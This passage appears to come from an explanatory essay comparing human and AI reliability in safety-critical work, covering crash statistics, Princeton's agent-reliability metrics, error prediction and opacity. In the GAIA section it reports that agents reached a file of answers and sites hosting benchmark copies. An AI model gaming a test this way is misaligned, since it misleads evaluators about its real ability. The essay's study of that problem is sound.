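Individual cases at least show that crews can do things no designer planned for. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) describes one such case, United Airlines flight 232. On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the plane's flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew, helped by an instructor who happened to be a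 passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The plane crashed on landing, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Pilots who later tried the approach in a simulator could not control the plane with any precision, and investigators concluded that nobody could train for such a landing.

Sarter and colleagues chose this flight and 13 others because the crew had prevented something worse, so their sample can't show how often crews succeed. They also compared five accidents in which both engines failed or lost power. The outcomes differed greatly, partly because of what the crews did. Staying calm helped, while startle and surprise made some crews perform worse.

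### The claim that human error causes over 90% of crashes

The best-known version of this claim, that human error causes 94% of road crashes, comes from the NHTSA survey. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the surroundings in 2%, and listed it as unknown in the rest.

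The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and NHTSA warns that it is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". For example, a driver on worn tyres might glance at a phone, brake late on a wet bend and skid. Better tyres, a dry road or a gentler bend might have prevented the crash, but investigators would assign the single critical reason to the driver because the late braking came last. The investigators also checked vehicles mainly visually, from the outside, and would have missed many internal faults.

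People still quote the figure as a share of causes, a practice that Streetsblog, a US transport news site, has complained about. One resident told Maine's legislature that, according to NHTSA, drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failures only 2%, then disputed the value of vehicle safety inspections. The survey is poor evidence on the value of inspections because its investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

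Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them would not remove 94%. An AI driver makes its own mistakes, and it also has to handle the dangerous situations that human drivers now keep from becoming crashes, which crash surveys don't record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI driver avoids 80 of every 100 present crashes. Suppose also that for every 100 crashes, human drivers prevent 2,000 others, such as when a child runs into the road, and that the AI fails to prevent 2% of these. That adds 40 crashes to the 20 that remain, for a total of 60. If the AI fails to prevent 5%, the total is 120, more than the original 100. The real numbers can only come from the crash records of driverless cars.

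Other industries have similar figures. In *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors in safety-critical industries*, Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024) collected estimates of 75% for aviation, 75% to 96% for shipping and 80% for the process industries. They note that the share varies with the definition of human error, and describe one classification that includes long-standing problems in an organisation's structure, policies or management. Since people design, maintain and manage every system, a definition that broad could cover nearly any accident, including one with no operator.

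Such figures still influence plans. In 2016 Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators of its proposed flying taxis would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes pilots make flying less safe and ignores what they do every day to keep it safe.

### When variability helps and when it harms

Whether variation helps seems to depend on the task. Joe and Boring describe research by Heimdal on crews that followed procedures word for word and crews whose workplaces did not require it. The literal crews were faster at simple tasks, while the flexible crews tended to be faster and more accurate at complex ones. Flexibility helps most when the procedure doesn't fit the situation, as on flight 232, and when people have time to try something, see the result and try again.

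Chandra and colleagues reviewed five accidents that the FAA picked as examples, and they call their insights somewhat speculative. They found that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, but that time pressure and a heavy workload before the malfunction could make the response worse. Massaiu saw crews fail or nearly fail even when they had plenty of time.

In fast and unfamiliar tasks there is little chance to correct a mistake. Under airline rules, a crew should generally abandon the landing and go around if the aircraft is badly placed or at the wrong speed shortly before touchdown. In the PARC/CAST data, crews landed anyway in 97% of such approaches. Most of these landings were within all limits, and about a tenth exceeded one, for instance by touching down slightly long. In the other 3% the crews went around, and 98% of those crews exceeded some limit, such as the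 maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots told the PARC/CAST group that going around can be very demanding, because they have to control a sudden surge of power close to the ground while reconfiguring the aircraft.

In monotonous work, such as driving on a long, straight road, there is little to adapt to, so a change in the driver's attention can hardly make driving safer. In NHTSA's survey, 41% of the driver-related reasons for crashes were failures to notice something, through inattention, distraction or not looking properly. Bad decisions made up 33% and poor handling of the car 11%.

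This makes steady, repetitive work well suited to automation, but a person who hands it over gets less practice. PARC/CAST found manual handling errors in over 60% of the 26 accidents it reviewed, some of them after the autopilot or automatic throttle had disconnected. The group had selected accidents relevant to such systems, so the share is weak evidence about accidents in general. The group also cites a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which found that pilots of more automated aircraft handled the controls differently from other pilots, particularly in abnormal situations. Many airlines and trainers told the group they feared that manual skills were declining, but few had direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on those skills.

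## How consistently AI components behave

People's performance varies with practice, fatigue and the situation. An AI component doesn't get tired, but how consistently it behaves depends on its type and how its operators run it.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. Engineers can freeze the weights when training ends. A network that reads a tank's level gauge from a camera image then does the same arithmetic each time, so on the same computer with the same software, it can give the same reading for the same image indefinitely. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight software and reactor protection systems must be repeatable in this way.

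A language model is also a network with fixed weights, but it outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, piece of a word), and a separate step picks one. That step usually picks at random, with likelier words chosen more often, and each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next pick. An agent built on a language model also acts on what it writes, for example by searching the web or changing a booking, and then continues from the result. One different word early on can therefore lead to a different search and a different answer.

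A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses each word. At zero, the program always takes the most likely word, so the same input should produce the same output. It often doesn't, and Rabanser and colleagues list rounding, server load and the timing of parallel computations as causes.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it still gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch can change how it splits up the sums. Parallel processors may also finish in a different order on each run. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two words are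 almost equally likely to come next, but a model chooses hundreds of words in a long answer, and one different word can change the rest.

### Small changes of input

Perfect repeatability, meaning the same output for the same input, is of limited use in a component that reads a gauge, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. The component also has to give the same answer for nearly identical pictures, and a repeatable network may not do so.

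A simplified network shows why. Suppose it judges a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and reports a safe level if the total is above zero. One picture gives a total of 3. Now change every pixel by 0.005, which nobody would notice, always in the direction that lowers the total:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 5

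The total drops to −2 and the network reports danger. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much. Camera noise would therefore almost never change the network's answer for this picture, though an attacker who knew the weights could. Noise can change the answer for a picture whose total is already close to zero. An ordinary level alarm also has borderline readings, and its engineers know which ones they are, but a network's border depends on 10,000 brightness values together, so nobody can draw it on a chart.

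For a language model, a reworded instruction is the equivalent of a slightly different picture. A customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and an agent that handles only one of them correctly is unreliable, even if its response to each wording never changes.

### How the Princeton tests work

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, built their tests to measure such behaviour separately from accuracy. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

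| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), separates successes from failures (discrimination), and does both together (the Brier score) |
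| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

"Predictability" here concerns the agent's own confidence, and not whether an observer can foresee its failures.

The agents worked through two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask for refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

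The protocol calls for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the provider allows it. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, don't offer that setting, so some of their variation may come from random sampling. A separate model wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

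To test robustness to faults, the researchers gave each call to an outside tool a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. In the published pseudocode, however, the test program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. Most models score close to 1.0 on this metric, but the low fault rate makes those scores less impressive.

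### The consistency score and its correction

For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The outcome consistency of the task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half succeed.

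An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. It succeeds on five runs in a row only 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Another agent with 90% accuracy might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. It would score 1, because always failing a task counts as consistent.

The preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake described on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website the Princeton group maintains. The group had estimated the variance with a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs, and then divided by p(1 − p). With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for any task with mixed results. Subtracting it from 1 gave a negative number, which the formula replaced with zero. An agent that passed a task four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that passed it twice.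 Four outside readers noticed the error, and the final version uses the formula above.

Even the corrected score tends to be too high when there are few runs. A task with a true pass rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so it scores 0.2 on average. Five runs, like small simulator trials, are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If an agent passes all five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

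### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent's confidence predicted its failures well, an engineer could send the doubtful cases to a person. Calibration and discrimination measure different aspects of how well confidence predicts failure.

To compute calibration, the researchers sort the tasks into ten bins by stated confidence. In each bin b they take the gap between the average confidence c and the success rate y, and weight it by the bin's share of all N tasks:

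calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* page counts ties as half:

discrimination = (pairs with the success rated higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 45 right, and reports 50% on another 40 and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second, so calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91. The 65 successes and 35 failures make 2,275 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 900 pairs and the same confidence in 1,075, which count as half, so discrimination is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275 ≈ 0.63. The agent's confidence is close to its accuracy on average but is a poor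 guide to which tasks it will fail. In the extreme case, an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% has perfect calibration and a discrimination of 0.5.

### What the tracker shows

The tracker covers 15 agents, with these models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings and GPT-5.5
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

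The most recent of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, so the newest models of late 2026 are absent.

The scores below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the pages for *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
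|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

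Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The gains varied by model. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the overall reliability score on the GAIA benchmark rose from 0.74 to 0.84. This closed 38% of the gap to a perfect score, whereas the increase in accuracy closed 61%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

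Consistency also depends on the task. GPT-5.5's consistency score, which combines outcomes, actions and resource use, is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page. τ-bench's airline tasks permit a small set of actions, while an agent answering a GAIA question can go anywhere on the web. Agents generally used similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

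Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, has not consistently improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash fails far fewer GAIA questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence is a worse predictor of which questions it will fail. On τ-bench its discrimination is 0.52, so sending its low-confidence cases to a person would be little better than sending cases at random.

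The predictability score hides this weakness because it tends to rise with accuracy. It is the Brier score, or 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is right 79.2% of the time and always reports 79.2% confidence would score about 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the same accuracy on GAIA, scores 0.80.

The airline results come from few observations. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% fits 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. The protocol specifies five runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts rounds to 79.5%. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5's consistency score means that it had mixed results on 5 tasks and the same result every time on the other 21.

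The group found a different problem with GAIA. Agents could reach a file containing the answers, and many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The group blocked both routes for the final version. An agent that finds the answers will look accurate and consistent, regardless of how it would perform on new questions.

Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench than earlier ones, and serious breaches were rare. Another language model judged that GPT-5.5 still broke at least one rule in about 6% of tasks. Across all models, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest.

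### Larger models and longer tasks

As models improve, their remaining errors could become more systematic or more random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. The paper calls a model more incoherent when variance makes up a larger share of its error. Across multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests, models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer and took more actions. Larger, more capable models were often more incoherent than smaller ones. As models grew, they became less incoherent on easy tasks but tended to become more incoherent on hard ones.

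Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while a model gets better. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although both kinds of error shrink. The finding therefore doesn't mean that larger models behave more erratically overall.

The Princeton results partly match this. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Some models became less consistent on harder questions. Others became more consistent, probably because they failed every time.

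Longer tasks are more likely to fail, even if errors at each step are rare. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

Redundancy helps against random errors, and a single component can provide it by running several times and taking the majority answer. If it is right 90% of the time on every case, the majority of five independent runs is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. Like other forms of redundancy, voting doesn't correct errors that repeat, and it lowers accuracy on hard cases. Where a single run is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Voting also has to happen before the component acts, because physical actions such as closing a valve can't be combined by majority vote.

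### Conditions unlike the training data

Test scores apply only to conditions like those of the test. Engineers use the term distribution shift for conditions that differ from the training data. The simplest kind is a change in how often familiar situations occur, such as the increase in shipping that doubled the ship-blind component's failure rate. An engineer who knows the failure rate in each situation can predict how such a change will affect the overall rate.

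Nobody can predict how an AI component will behave in a condition missing from the data. Suppose a network has learned to read a gauge with a white dial, and the plant then installs a black one. A typical classifying network divides 100% of its confidence among the categories it learned, such as "normal" and "high", and has no category for unfamiliar inputs. It may therefore assign 98% to "normal" for a dial unlike any in its training data, even if its confidence was well calibrated on white dials. An operator might also misread the black dial but would at least notice that it was new.

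Physical systems can meet such conditions even when no part has failed, as the Tesla at Williston did when a truck crossed its path. Rabanser and colleagues cite an automotive standard, ISO/PAS 21448, that covers unknown unsafe scenarios and the limits of sensors working as designed. Their own tests include only mild shifts, such as renamed data fields and different date formats, and they acknowledge that deployed agents face many others. Neither benchmark involves steering a vehicle or controlling a plant, so the high robustness scores do not show how well a camera-based component would work in fog.

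### The missing scores for people

People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly, but that success rate doesn't show whether the same person would get the same questions right next week. Few studies have tested people with the repeated runs that the Princeton group used for agents. Researchers can reset an agent so that nothing carries over from the last attempt, but a crew that met a faulty gauge in one simulator session will look for one in the next.

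The nearest substitute is to treat different crews as repeated runs of one average crew. At Halden, all ten crews started feed-and-bleed in time in the basic scenario, which gives a consistency score of 1. With faulty gauges, only three of the ten did, which gives (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. These scores include both differences between crews and the variation each crew would show across repeated runs, while an agent's score includes only variation across its own runs.

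## Whether people can foresee the failures of people and of AI

Whether a component's failures can be foreseen depends on who is watching it, but its consistency does not. A supervisor has to know when to step in, often within seconds, and a designer has to know where to put a safeguard long before anything goes wrong. They can't learn either from an error rate. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) say that a car that often misses pedestrians at night, but never by day, is safer than one that makes fewer mistakes at random, because the driver knows to take over after dark.

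Designers sometimes add a human supervisor because they can't inspect the AI. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, propose this for US Navy weapons. The Navy's safety reviewers require a thorough code check for any critical function, which is impractical for machine-learned functions. But a function counts as less critical if a person can intervene, so for each task Nagy and Miller ask whether the person can observe the machine, predict its actions and direct it. In their example of a delivery robot, a screen shows the planned route and lets the user take over or cancel.

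Such a screen shows the robot's next move, but the supervisor also has to judge whether that move is a mistake. Nagy and Miller describe a weapon whose data list the height of a turning point as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres, so the weapon is likely to fly into the ground. A route display that used the same data would not reveal the error.

### The lunar lander experiment

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people foresee an AI's failures and another person's. The study used a computer game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. It tended to land outside the flags and then slide along the ground into the gap between them. Human players often steadied the craft above the middle before descending.

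The participants were 119 university students, who each played 30 practice rounds and landed successfully in 10.5% of them on average. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by the AI and 20 by a trained human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. Students could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback between guesses. The AI and the human operator each landed successfully in 60% of their recordings. Only some of the students knew whether they were watching the AI or the human.

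| Share of correct guesses | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students predicted the human operator better in every case. Knowing who was flying made no significant difference, so Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's different way of landing. Overall, students who knew who was flying correctly predicted about 59% of the AI's landings and 68% of the human operator's. Someone who answered "success" every time would have scored 60%, slightly better than the students did on the AI, but would have predicted none of the failures.

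The students did not notice the gap and gave similar estimates of how many guesses they had got right for the AI and for the human operator. Students who were better at landing the craft were no better at predicting, but they estimated their own accuracy about 2 points higher for each 10 percentage points of extra success in practice.

The students were novices who received no feedback, so the experiment can't show what an experienced supervisor would learn. They had also just flown the craft themselves for 30 rounds, which may have helped them judge the human operator. Failures were also far more common than in most safety-critical work. Suppose only 10 landings in 1,000 fail, and the students who knew the pilot keep the same accuracy on successes and failures. They would flag about five of the AI's ten failures, along with 380 good landings. For the human operator, they would flag about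 seven failures and 300 good landings, and few control rooms could work with either number of false alarms.

### Why people misjudge where an AI will fail

Someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add two numbers. People judge one another on this assumption, which makes an easy mistake more revealing than a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all trainees are skilled. Skilled trainees fail 1% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while unskilled trainees fail 20% and 90%. The chance that a trainee is skilled, after one failure, is then

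after a hard task: 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 36%

after an easy task: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%

An instructor is right to worry more about a mistake on an easy task than about one on a hard task. The same reasoning fails for an AI if it finds different tasks hard than people do.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested how well people predict the mistakes of ChatGPT 3.5 and of other people. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests and measured difficulty by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, against 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard questions. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Their expectations fell about half as steeply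 with difficulty as they did for another person's answers, so they did not treat ChatGPT entirely like a human.

People can also generalise too far from a success. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements from people who saw a language model's answer to one question and then said whether it changed their expectations for another. They then used a program trained to imitate these judgements to estimate how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 did best when wrong answers and missed opportunities counted equally. It did worst when users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure, but the eight scores then differed by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

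A model can do worse in use than another model even if it is at least as good on every question. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may rely on it for all three subjects. If the user asks it equal numbers of questions in each, it gets two thirds right. The user trusts the first model only with arithmetic, so it correctly answers every question it is given.

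### Task difficulty for people and for language models

Users could rely on models for easy tasks if the models made no errors on them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether models released between 2020 and 2023 had a level of difficulty below which they made no errors. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and the researchers scaled difficulty by how often people expected to fail.

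Models generally made more errors on tasks that people expected to be harder, but they still made errors on very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Later models gave plausible wrong answers where early ones had often given no real answer. People who checked the outputs missed many errors, and only easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty came close to being safe.

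Those models are now old, and the paper did not cover models that use outside tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. More recent work still finds a mismatch. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. The study examined those puzzles and did not identify a single cause. A supervisor who withheld the puzzles people found hardest would have kept the model from many it could solve.

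On the French quiz questions in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models averaged 60% at beginner level and 48% at expert level. On the six topics with the lowest model scores, models stayed close to random guessing at every level, while the five people tested did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions. Choosing topics for their low model scores partly explains the flat result, but a user who saw a model fail an expert question on one of these topics still could not safely assume that it would get a beginner question right.

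### Learning to predict an AI's errors

Supervisors can gain experience that the students in the lander experiment lacked. Dreyfuss and Raux tested how much experience helps, using a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones, each marked with its own colour. People got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while ChatGPT got 66% right in both sets. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to a human or to the AI and saw each result. They then chose who would answer ten more from each set.

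The best choice was a human for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones. Of the participants who had used a version of the AI with a name and a human-like manner, 55% chose this, compared with 73% of those who had used a version presented as a plain "black box". People therefore seem to learn an AI's pattern of errors more easily when it appears less human. The best choice had only a small advantage, though. It yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving every question to the AI.

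These participants also had many failures to learn from, because the AI got a third of the questions wrong. But an operator whose AI fails once in 100 cases on average has a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 60 cases. Even contrary evidence may not correct people's expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing that they were not.

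Testers can measure where an AI is weak and publish the results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used a language model to rate the demands of 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and how unusual the question is. An AI's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If its logical reasoning is at level 2 and a task demands level 4, it will probably fail, even if it is strong on the other scales.

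They then trained simple programs to use these ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. For comparison, they trained other programs on the questions' text. The scores below measure discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
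| Question text, read by a language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as an average of word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On unfamiliar material, the ratings held up less well for models that reason step by step. For OpenAI's o1, discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

If the program's ratings for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.84 means that catching 90% of failures also requires sending 45% of the good cases to a person. At 0.75, the share rises to 63%. Either score would save a supervisor some work, but the supervisor would still have to check many of the good cases.

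Pacchiardi and colleagues got weaker results when they tested 492 pairings, each of a language model and a program that predicted the model's errors from the question text. Most of the programs performed close to chance, and the best scored about 0.7. Part of the difference is probably that a program tested on 20 varied benchmarks can score well by recognising the harder ones, while these programs had to tell apart questions within a single benchmark. When the researchers required the model to be right on more than 95% of the questions a program accepted, almost no questions qualified. They also cite a 2024 test in which people barely beat random guessing at predicting GPT-4's answers.

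A program may predict a model's failures better if it can read the model's internal activity. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes on this activity to predict success before the model starts to answer, and distinguishes tasks that people find hard from tasks that the model tends to fail. Asking the model is less promising. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models' own ratings of difficulty barely tracked their success on a graduate economics exam, except on the hardest tasks.

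### What happens after an update

An update can make this knowledge out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an error predictor usually needs a record of successes and failures from the specific model whose errors it predicts. The method of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues requires testers to rerun the rated questions on each new model, but the ratings stay valid, and a smaller set of questions gives nearly the same ability profile. Training the predictor then takes about four seconds. Repeating the process for a new language model therefore takes fairly little work, but the scales do not cover navigation, images or robots, so a new version of a component that steers a car or reads a gauge needs its own trials.

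Users have no equivalent of rerunning a test when a model changes. Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change as they come to understand language models better, but neither they nor Dreyfuss and Raux replaced the model partway through to see whether old habits carried over. Until a study does this, it is safer to assume that an operator's experience applies only to the version they used. An operator of a safety-critical system can at least refuse an update until engineers have tested it.

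### Fewer strange errors or more familiar ones

Suppose that a supervisor prevents every error they foresee. The errors that remain are then

remaining errors = errors made × (1 − share foreseen)

In the lander experiment, students who knew the pilot foresaw about 66% of the human operator's failures and 54% of the AI's, so they missed 34% and 46%. At those rates, the AI is the safer choice if it makes less than about three quarters as many errors as the person. If the supervisor foresaw 90% of the person's errors but only 10% of the AI's, the AI would have to make less than one ninth as many. An AI can therefore be safer even when its errors are harder to foresee, if it makes few enough of them and each error does similar harm.

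It matters less that an AI's errors are strange if a safeguard works whatever their cause. The tank's automatic trip is such a safeguard, provided no single fault can affect both it and the AI. If equipment can detect the condition that causes the AI's errors, the AI may also be easier to make safe than a person whose attention lapses without warning.

An AI is harder to make safe than a person when the only protection is a supervisor's sense of which tasks are difficult. The supervisor will watch closely during a complicated emergency and relax during routine work. That is the right way to supervise a competent colleague, but if an AI fails at an easy task, the supervisor will be paying the least attention when it happens.

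## Whether AI is harder to understand than a human decision-maker

A supervisor who knew why an AI component gives its outputs could better predict which tasks it would get wrong. But a large neural network computes each output through millions of small calculations, and even its developers usually can't explain why these produce the output they do. Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a person or a model produced an output. People are opaque too, since nobody can trace an operator's decision through the brain cells behind it.

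In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if that means waiting for better technology. Philosophers disagree about whether this holds AI to a stricter standard than people, and whether doing so would be wrong.

### The charge of a double standard

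Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers could not meet such a demand either. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in steps:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
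3. It is therefore a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.

A judge can list the factors behind a sentence but can't say how their brain weighed them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) makes the same point about hiring committees, which may report that a candidate lacks experience but don't describe the brain activity behind their decision. The paper bases the demand for transparency on personal autonomy, which unexplained decisions by people or machines can threaten.

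Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her wish to save is enough to explain her choice. Zerilli and colleagues want AI explanations to take this form as well. A car insurer, for example, could tell a customer how heavily its program counted night driving against them. They accept stricter standards for both people and AI where the stakes are higher, and stricter standards for AI if it becomes far more accurate and fair than people.

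Their examples are mostly judges, lenders and officials, who have to justify their decisions to the people affected. Accident investigators look beyond an operator's reasons. They ask how long a pilot had been awake and whether two switches looked alike, and human reliability analysts explain errors by workload and time pressure. These are explanations by design, because they concern how people function. Many errors can only be explained this way, since a driver who fails to notice a child does not do so for a reason. In safety work, then, a single standard for people and AI would require explanations by design for both.

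### How well people know their own reasons

In an experiment reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position when giving their reasons.

In a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they gave apparently sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

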